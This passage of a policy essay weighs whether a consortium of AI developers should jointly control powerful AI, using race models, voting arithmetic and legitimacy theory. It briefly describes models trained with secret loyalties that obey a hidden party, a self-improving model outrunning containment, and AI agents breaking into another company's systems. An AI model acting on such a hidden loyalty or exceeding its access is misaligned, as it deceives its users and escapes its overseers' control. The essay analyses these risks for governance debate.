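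Taken strictly, the argument from knowledge would support giving each developer sole charge of its own system rather than joint authority, because Google and OpenAI engineers do not see each other's unreleased models. Before the other members of a consortium could vote on a rival's system, its developer would have to brief them. A briefing good enough for Google's executives should be good enough for a public board with capable technical staff. Rivals who have built similar systems would understand the system faster, but a public board could hire people with the same experience.

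### When speed helps

Speed matters a great deal when something has already gone wrong, and nobody should need a legislature's vote to stop a runaway test. AISI's one-hour shutdown is a good example of a fast response, and OpenAI would have spared Hugging Face much trouble if it had reacted as quickly in late May.

The value of speed depends on what happens if the decision is mistaken. Suppose that waiting a week before an action would do harm *D*, and that a week of scrutiny has a probability *p* of revealing that the action is a mistake that would do irreparable harm *L*. Waiting is then worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *D*. If the action is to stop a test, *L* is some lost computing time, while *D* may be a growing intrusion into other people's systems, so the developer should stop at once. If the action is to disable another country's networks, *L* could be a war. If *L* is a thousand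 times *D*, a week's delay is worthwhile even if the chance of discovering a mistake is only slightly above one in a thousand.

The decision is harder when delay could cause irreversible harm. An enemy may be about to strike, or a model may be improving itself so fast that in a week nobody will be able to contain it. *D* is then also enormous, and the calculation no longer favours waiting. But many such emergencies, certainly including the self-improving model, call for somebody to stop or isolate a system. A law could authorise developers in advance to do that at any hour without also authorising them to attack anyone. The authority to stop a system would also need limits, since switching off a model that hospitals depend on could kill people.

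A consortium would also lose some of the speed that is supposed to justify it. Under a k-of-n rule, several competitors would have to examine the evidence before the group could act. The developers' talks about pacing, which had gone on for weeks without producing an agreement, suggest that doing this properly would take time. If the competitors voted within the hour instead, they would mostly be taking the word of the company that built the system. A single firm acting alone could decide fastest, but few people would want it to order a decisive use for that reason.

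### The central bank comparison

Democracies sometimes delegate important decisions to unelected experts, and the independent central bank is the best-known example. Expertise is only part of the reason. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government that controls monetary policy is tempted to promise low inflation and then let prices rise to create a short boom. Businesses and workers learn to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Handing the decision to officials who do not face the next election makes the promise believable.

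The Bank of England shows how narrow such a delegation can be. Parliament gave it the goal of stable prices by law, and the Treasury sets the target of 2 per cent inflation a year. A committee of nine, made up of Bank officials and outside members whom the chancellor appoints, sets the interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year and publishes its votes. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can take over the decision, by an order that lapses unless Parliament approves it. The committee can change a wrong rate at its next meeting. A bad rate can still do lasting damage by causing a recession, but the committee usually has time to notice the problem and respond.

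Of the four powers over a world-altering system, pacing resembles this most closely. Every few months, a committee could tighten or loosen a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. Pacing also has a similar commitment problem, since each developer is tempted to speed up even if all would prefer a slower race.

But even for pacing, the comparison with central banks fails in two ways. First, central banks have a published measure of inflation to aim at, whereas policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to OpenAI's blueprint. Without such a measure, a legislature could neither set the committee a clear goal nor tell whether it had met it. Second, a developer consortium would set the pace for its own members' products, whereas Barclays and HSBC do not set the Bank of England's interest rate, despite their knowledge of banking.

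Decisive uses of the system fit the independent-agency model much worse. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to independent agencies only when they can specify the goal, and when the agency will not have to make big choices about society's values or shift the distribution of political power. A decision to disable another country's networks would meet neither condition, and the developers could not reverse it at a later meeting.

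## Is joint control safer than rivalry or control by one firm?

Joint control might be worth having even if the developers had no special knowledge, because companies that fear one another take risks that none of them would take without rivals. A company can pause by itself after a serious enough incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. But it is much harder for a company to stay paused while its competitors continue.

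A company with no rivals would not have this problem, but it would have enormous power and nobody to check it. Supporters of a consortium hope it could avoid both dangers.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

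A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking, since a team can add at most one point to its score by abandoning all its precautions.

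Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its system is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The two effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Every team therefore chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

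With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five. Nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how a consortium could help. A merger reduces the number of teams, while shared projects and common aims reduce enmity. Members could also agree to take more precautions than each would choose alone, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest for especially dangerous races.

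Adding teams can lower or raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks. A disaster then happens only if the winner is weak, which means that every team is weak, and this becomes less likely as more teams enter. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. When skill matters less, with *μ* at 1, the extra teams raise the risk from 56 per cent to 72 per cent.

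The race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, and it takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. With five teams, *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 22 per cent when capability is public, 1.3 per cent when teams know only their own, and zero when they know no team's capability, including their own. But public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low.

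Even the weakest form of cooperation, exchanging information, may make companies race harder if they go on racing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to tell one another about worrying capabilities, which also reveals something about their progress. But secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

The race model assumes that each team knows how much risk it is taking, but OpenAI did not in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The model also counts any working system as a success, whatever its owner does with it. Under these assumptions, the ideal number of teams is one, because a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. The model therefore supports a monopoly at least as well as it supports a consortium.

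### When rivals can cooperate

A consortium of separate companies also has to hold together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which they wrote at OpenAI, worked out when cooperation is rational for competitors. They imagine two companies that can each cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, or defect. A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it believes that the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

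*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions make this more likely:

- high trust, meaning a high *p*;
- a large shared gain when both cooperate (a high *a*);
- low exposure, so that a company loses little if nobody returns its restraint (*b* is not too low);
- low advantage, so that a company gains little by exploiting another's restraint (a low *c*);
- a shared downside, meaning heavy losses for everyone if all defect (a low *d*).

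Invented payoffs show how much these conditions matter. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is −10, *c* is 8 and *d* is 0. A company should then cooperate only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the other will too. If outside inspectors could catch a cheat within weeks, cutting the loss from being cheated from 10 to 2, it would need to be only more than 50 per cent sure. But if exploiting a cooperative rival paid 12, no amount of trust would justify cooperating. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round cooperation becomes rational only if the payoffs change, for example through a heavy fine.

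Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators fits this analysis well because inspection raises trust and limits exposure. The White House Accord does less because it has no penalty for defecting, which leaves the reward for defecting largely unchanged. The incidents of 2026 have probably made the shared downside easier to see.

The race is close, which works against cooperation. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to find it harder to cooperate, because each has more to gain from betraying the others and knows that the others do too. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind 1.58 million, but the estimates are so uncertain that either could have been ahead.

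Companies have more reason to cooperate when they interact repeatedly, because one that cheats this month can expect retaliation next month. But as Askell and colleagues point out, very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Companies may therefore find an agreement easiest to reach well before anyone has a world-altering system, and hardest in the last few months, when it would matter most.

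Some critics think we should not rely on such agreements for safety. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. It also describes most leaders of AI companies as too unreliable to make deals with. That judgement rests partly on private impressions, which others may not share. The point about replacement is more serious, because other companies can't rely much on a chief executive's promise if investors can remove whoever keeps it.

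Askell and colleagues also mean something quite modest by cooperation. Companies can agree on minimum safety standards and still compete on everything else, and none of them needs a vote on how another uses its system. The dangers of racing are therefore a good reason to set common standards, and perhaps to agree on a pace of development, but they don't by themselves justify joint authority over how systems are used.

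### The danger of a single winner

That argument concerns what a company might do after winning. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or a government, could use advanced AI to seize power. Like Bostrom, they worry that such a group would no longer need the cooperation of many people.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to those leaders. Somebody could plant a secret loyalty in a system, so that it appears to serve its users but obeys someone else at a decisive moment, and the system could pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps build. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

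Joint control would make it harder for one company to use its AI system to stage a coup, though it would prevent some methods better than others. If four of five companies must approve each major use, and their staff can see what the system is capable of, its owner no longer has the exclusive access that a coup would need. The owner would also struggle to install systems openly loyal to it in an army or a ministry without the others noticing. Secret loyalties are the hardest to stop, because a company could train a model to be secretly loyal to it and then ask its partners to approve an innocent-looking use. The partners would have to inspect how the company trained the model, and even then they might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

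Forethought gives two related reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a single democracy. Each member fears that the others will dominate it, so it insists on checks. And since few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. This reasoning should apply to chief executives too, as long as they decide independently.

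One could object that competing companies already check one another. As long as several of them have comparable systems, nobody has exclusive access to the best AI. A merged project would end that balance by putting the only leading system under one board, the kind of small group that Davidson and colleagues worry about. Forethought also lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralising development. A shared veto over separately owned systems is safer in this respect, because a member that suspected the others of plotting would still have a powerful system of its own.

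### Five keys

A hypothetical example shows how much protection a vote can give. Suppose that five companies are considering a harmful act, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, independently of the others. If one approval is enough, the chance that the act goes ahead is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5, where 0.9^5 is the chance that all five refuse). If four approvals are needed, the chance is 0.046 per cent (5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 for exactly four approvals, plus 0.1^5 for all five).

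Strict rules also block good acts. Suppose each company would approve a good act with probability 0.9. The table shows how often each rule fails, and how often a harmful act goes ahead if there is also a 5 per cent chance that one shared pressure sways all five companies.

| Approvals needed | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act fails | Harmful act goes ahead, with shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
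| One of five | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.046% | 8% | 5.0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Rivalry resembles the one-of-five rule because, if each company has a comparable system and can act alone, a single misjudgement is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have called this problem the unilateralist's curse. A monopolist would go wrong 10 per cent of the time, which is better than the 41 per cent under the one-of-five rule but much worse than a majority vote.

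The best voting rule depends on the stakes. If harmful and good proposals come up equally often, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile only when the harm from a bad act would be more than nine times the benefit of a good one. Requiring all five instead of four is worthwhile only when the harm would be more than 729 times the benefit. An ordinary product release would rarely justify requiring even four approvals, but an attack that might start a war could justify requiring all five.

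These figures assume that the consortium's members go wrong independently. With the 5 per cent chance of a shared pressure, the four-of-five risk rises more than a hundredfold, to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00046, or about 5 per cent. A monopolist facing the same chance of pressure would go wrong 14.5 per cent of the time, so the consortium would be about three times safer, down from more than two hundred times safer without the pressure.

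Adding companies and requiring more approvals would barely reduce the total risk. With nine companies and a requirement of seven approvals, the risk from independent mistakes falls to about 0.0003 per cent, but the total stays at 5 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared pressure nearly halves the total risk. A consortium should therefore worry more about how similar its members are than about their number.

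### What the firms share

The five leading American developers are much less independent than their rivalry suggests. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Even developers with different shareholders are exposed to the same market swings, since roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios. If a rash decision seemed likely to stop a crash, several boards would be tempted to make it at the same time.

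Frontier AI developers also depend on the same few suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A company that rents chips from another developer that shares control of the system may hesitate to vote against that developer.

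Further up the supply chain, there are even fewer suppliers to choose from. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A supplier with few or no competitors could put pressure on every member of a consortium at once.

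Staff move between the companies and take their beliefs with them. Askell, for instance, later left OpenAI for Anthropic. Employees of several developers signed the same letter on pacing, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Shared beliefs may well be correct, but if all five companies wrongly believed that a Chinese rival was about to overtake them, they could all approve the same reckless act.

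Finally, the key-holders are all based in the same country. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so one government could pressure all the key-holders at once. That government pushed for caution when it intervened in the summer of 2026, but it could push just as hard for an attack. A sixth American developer would add little protection against this, far less than a key-holder abroad with no financial stake in AI.

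### Developers outside the consortium

Economists call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced this definition in a 1983 paper on price leadership. Suppose that in a cartel with *m* members, each member earns *M*(*m*) and each outsider earns *O*(*m*). No member gains by leaving if *M*(*m*) is at least *O*(*m* − 1), and no outsider gains by joining if *O*(*m*) is at least *M*(*m* + 1).

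A stable cartel can still fail at its purpose. In a price cartel, outsiders often do best, because they enjoy the high prices without limiting their own sales. A Chinese developer could likewise let American companies slow down, benefit from whatever safety this brought, and use the time to catch up, so it would have no reason to join. The more it gained from staying outside, the more tempted each member would be to leave. A consortium devoted to restraint could therefore be stable only if it were small or if somebody punished outsiders.

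How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are about as close. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months overall. In October it put their lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

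Government testers report similar gaps. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In earlier tests of open models, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to an OpenAI model from December 2025. In April, CAISI had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

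The true lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open ones trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Counting the American companies' unreleased models would lengthen the lag further. But even a year would be a short time to settle how the world should use such a system.

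Open-weight models are especially hard to control because nobody can recall them once they are released. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A consortium could prevent its members' models from doing this, but anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could still use it.

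Slowing down would use up the members' lead over outside developers. If the members halved their pace and outsiders kept theirs, a developer seven months behind would catch up in fourteen months, and one four months behind in eight. Outsiders might slow down as well, since they learn a good deal from the leaders' models and papers, but a consortium could not count on it.

The outsiders' main weakness is computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggling fills part of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent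 of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies China had the equivalent of around two million H100s, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the chips, which suggests that following takes far fewer chips than leading. The five leading developers were also using only about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million. A newcomer with enough money could rent capacity from a cloud company that had made no commitment to the consortium.

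A consortium could try to make joining more attractive. Under Forethought's plan, countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, even if they did not join. Countries that kept training them would lose their AI-related trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using access to advanced chips as the main incentive. Governments can make such offers and threats. Companies could sell access to their models and perhaps shares, but they could not guarantee any country's sovereignty or control the world's trade in chips.

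A capable Chinese developer would be the most valuable member to add. It would bring in a serious competitor and make the members' votes more independent, because it has a different host government and mostly different investors. It would also be the hardest to admit, because neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other country's companies share control of its best systems.

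Leaving the Chinese team out could even make the race worse. In the version of the race model where nobody knows anyone's capability, six teams with an enmity (*e*) of 0.3 face a 44 per cent risk of disaster if *μ* is 1. If the five American teams merge, two teams remain. But if the merger alarms the Chinese team so much that each side comes to see the other's victory as a disaster, *e* rises to 1 and the risk rises to 50 per cent.

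The outsider also undoes most of the protection that voting provides. Leaving shared pressure aside, the four-of-five rule reduced the risk of a harmful act to 0.046 per cent. If a sixth company with a comparable system stays outside the group and has the same 10 per cent chance of misjudging the act, the risk returns to 10 per cent. The five members could vote unanimously to forbid attacks on power grids and could help grid operators defend themselves, but they could not inspect the sixth company's system, vote on its use or switch it off.

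## What would entitle private firms to decide for everyone?

Even if five developers voted independently and reached the right answer, people outside the companies could fairly ask what gave the developers the right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule. It is legitimate in the sociological sense, the only one polls can measure, if people widely believe that it has that right.

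The right to rule is more than a record of good decisions. People under a legitimate institution have a reason to follow even the rules they dislike, as club members do once they have agreed to the club's rules. If a developer consortium had this right and banned some use of AI, a government that thought the ban foolish would still have some reason to respect it.

### The consent of the governed

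John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Modern democracies meet this standard loosely, by letting voters choose and remove their rulers. A consortium's member companies would consent to its rules, and their customers would have accepted terms of service, but people who had never used their products would have agreed to neither.

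Consent gives a consortium some authority over its own members. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that professional associations, trade unions and clubs also govern their members, but that their powers are either very limited or depend on the state's laws and enforcement. Members' consent would therefore entitle a consortium to tell them how to guard their model weights, but not to decide things on behalf of outsiders, which any use of a world-altering system involves.

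### Everyone whom the decision affects

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. This all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected can depend on what is decided. Suppose officials must choose between a project that would change only Anna's life and one that would change only Ben's. If only people actually affected by the decision may vote, nobody can know whether Anna or Ben is entitled to vote until the vote is over.

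The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in a 2007 article that the all-affected principle must cover everyone whom any of the possible choices might affect. This would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*), which Goodin admits is impractical. Lagerspetz objects that theorists wanted to use the principle to set the boundaries of a democracy, and on Goodin's reading it sets none.

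That objection matters less here, because a world-altering system could change most people's lives on almost any reading of "affect". About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States. A consortium of American companies falls far short of this standard.

A more troubling objection from Lagerspetz is that if a thousand people have a real stake in a decision and a million others can vote on it too, the million can outvote the thousand. Suppose the whole world voted on disabling one country's networks. The people of that country would have far more at stake than anyone else, but the rest of the world could easily outvote them. So even a perfect global election would need to protect minorities.

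In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin proposes a limited higher tier of government, elected by everyone whom states affect or subject to their laws across borders. He thinks equal votes are fair if such a body handles enough different matters for people's stakes to even out over time. But he doubts this would work for a single-purpose body, which an elected council on AI would be. Nothing like his higher tier exists, and every current candidate for authority over AI, including the US government, would fail the all-affected principle. The principle is therefore more useful for identifying who has no say than for choosing between the candidates.

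### Good results

Developers might have a stronger claim to authority if it could rest on results. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, describes two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from procedures that make rulers respond to what people want. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from solving their common problems effectively. A consortium of developers has almost no input legitimacy, but it could claim some output legitimacy if it prevented a disaster.

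Scharpf limits that claim. He denies that good performance on one side can fully make up for a deficit on the other, and he thinks rulers need a stronger justification when more is at stake. People may accept technical product standards from officials they have never heard of, but not a decision that puts their lives or property at risk. Output legitimacy also requires safeguards against rulers who serve themselves, such as courts, individual rights and elections, and a consortium would have to rely on the state for most of these.

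A legislature can overrule an independent agency such as the Bank of England, or end its independence, by passing an ordinary law. Congress could also restrict or dissolve an American consortium, which is a real check on the consortium's power over pacing and access. But no law could undo an attack the consortium had already ordered.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave perhaps the best general argument for authority based on results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if following its instructions helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by using their own judgement. A patient may have good reason to follow a doctor's orders without having elected the doctor. But Raz excluded matters that are more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Engineers might have authority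 in Raz's sense over how to isolate a dangerous model, but whether a country should risk war is surely a matter for its own people.

Good procedures can also help. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput" to Scharpf's two categories, meaning the efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness of the process between input and output. A consortium could quickly improve its throughput by publishing its votes and the reasons for them, and by inviting comments. That would make it better run, but it would not justify having these particular companies run it.

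### A test for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane's own test is less demanding. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, and they do not require worldwide democracy, because the world lacks the shared political community and institutions that democracy on that scale would need. An institution has a better claim to legitimacy the more of their three main criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them. They also expect it to have the continuing consent of democratic states and to let outsiders judge and challenge it.

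Their first criterion, minimal moral acceptability, is that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. A consortium that only tested models and restricted access to them would probably pass, but one that kept ordering attacks on power grids would fail because people would die in the blackouts.

Comparative benefit means that an institution must provide something that people could not otherwise get. Its claim to authority weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without an excessively burdensome transition. A consortium that enforced common safety standards might well pass this test when compared with an unrestrained race, but it would lose this advantage once a competent public regulator could do the same job. It already fails the test for decisive uses, because states have armed forces, courts and legislatures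 for such decisions, however imperfect.

An institution fails the criterion of integrity if its conduct departs egregiously from its own procedures or goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. No consortium exists yet to judge, but its likely members have a mixed record. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible for that research in May 2024, and people who knew the team's work said it never received that share. This broken promise is a reason not to conclude that a consortium would meet the criterion, although one case doesn't establish a pattern.

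A consortium would do worst on accountability. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and the power to penalize it when it does not. The right people must also hold that power. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A consortium could likewise answer promptly to its members' investors while people in Nairobi or Jakarta had no way to make it explain its decisions.

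Secrecy makes it harder to justify private firms deciding for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason to withhold their methods for attacking cryptography, and a consortium with a more dangerous system would have to withhold more. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness but say the presumption in its favour should be very strong, because the public cannot respond democratically to secret action by unaccountable officials. A consortium could withhold an attack method under that standard, but it would be much harder to defend withholding how its members voted or what they were voting on.

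The consortium also lacks the consent of democratic states. The US government backed the White House Accord, but that backing gave the companies no authority over anyone else, and no other democracy signed it.

### Governments without a mandate

A defender of the developers could reply that many governments have no democratic mandate either, but that does not give a company such as Google one. The V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024 and estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Buchanan and Keohane accept part of the defender's point, since they argue that an illegitimate state has no legitimacy to pass on by consenting. A dictator's lack of a mandate is a reason to prefer democratic governments to other ones, though states may still have to bargain with dictators for practical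 reasons.

Even an elected government has no mandate from people abroad. In 1998, Scharpf gave the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, although no French voter had authorised the bank's decisions. This is a serious objection to letting the US government alone order a decisive use of the system. But it does not favour American companies, because they have no mandate from foreigners or from Americans.

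Whether the consortium is entitled to decide depends partly on whether it is ordering a use of the system or refusing one. Lagerspetz takes it as clear that only harms give people a right to participate in a decision. If so, a company that declines to attack another country needs nobody's permission. Declining to share a cure for a disease is a harder case, though Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Assuming that a company has a right to rule because it has the system would be just as wrong.

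### Emergencies

Whoever first has a world-altering system must decide something, even if only to switch it off. Under Buchanan and Keohane's test, an institution that fails one or two of the criteria may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct its failing. Suppose a consortium member's model learns on a Friday night to break most of the encryption in use. For a few days, the consortium might meet all three conditions.

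A developer that has to make some decisions about a world-altering system does not thereby gain the right to make all of them. A builder who digs up an unexploded bomb should order people back and call the authorities, but has no right to choose where to detonate it. A developer could likewise isolate its system, secure the weights, warn the likely victims and leave the remaining decisions to a public body.

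Emergency powers are also hard to end. The Romans appointed a dictator for a particular task and no more than six months. The practice held for about three centuries, but Sulla later took the office without a time limit, and Caesar took it for life. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later because successive presidents renewed it.

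In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Clinton Rossiter concluded that the people who hold emergency powers should never decide when those powers begin or end. For a consortium, this means a public body would have to declare the emergency, the power would have to expire on a fixed date, and only outsiders could renew it. Outsiders would also need a way to enforce the date, such as control of the system's electricity supply or some of its keys. Even this might fail if the system were improving itself, because the consortium would be better able to resist by the deadline.

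These rules could make a power to pause or isolate a system temporary, since the system can return to service when the power lapses. An expiry date offers little protection against a decisive use of the system, because the effects are permanent.

### What the public thinks

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about AI companies and governments in general, and have found that people distrust both. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Slightly more, 62 per cent, had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of registered voters distrusted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

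Poll answers to "who should decide?" depend on the options offered. When another Fox News poll asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, ahead of state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) and the president (11 per cent). The industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61 per cent. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry to regulate it.

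People want more control over the companies, whoever exercises it. Navigator Research found that 66 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, wanted more regulation of AI, while 12 per cent wanted less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults told AP-NORC the same month that the US government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Yet they had little confidence in either party to manage it, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of voters opposed letting companies build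 superintelligent AI at all.

A consortium would thus start with little legitimacy in the sociological sense, at least in the United States. These polls suggest that independent experts would improve the public standing of either a consortium or a government, but they do not show that people would accept a government's decision more readily than a consortium's.

### What the company heads say

The heads of the companies do not claim a mandate. When an interviewer on *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but ten years later OpenAI has no such board.

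OpenAI's blueprint would bar any one company or "special interest group" from controlling the pace of AI, which would seem to rule out a consortium. But OpenAI also proposes that developers be free to release a model without penalty if the government's testers miss their deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware. A government that underfunded its testers would in effect return the decision to the companies.

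Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks such statements deserve limited trust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

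Karpf's best argument responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf thinks bank supervisors matter only because governments require them and can impose draconian fines. He also questions who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earned, and that they would not be independent if Anthropic's backers paid them well. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before both firms collapsed.

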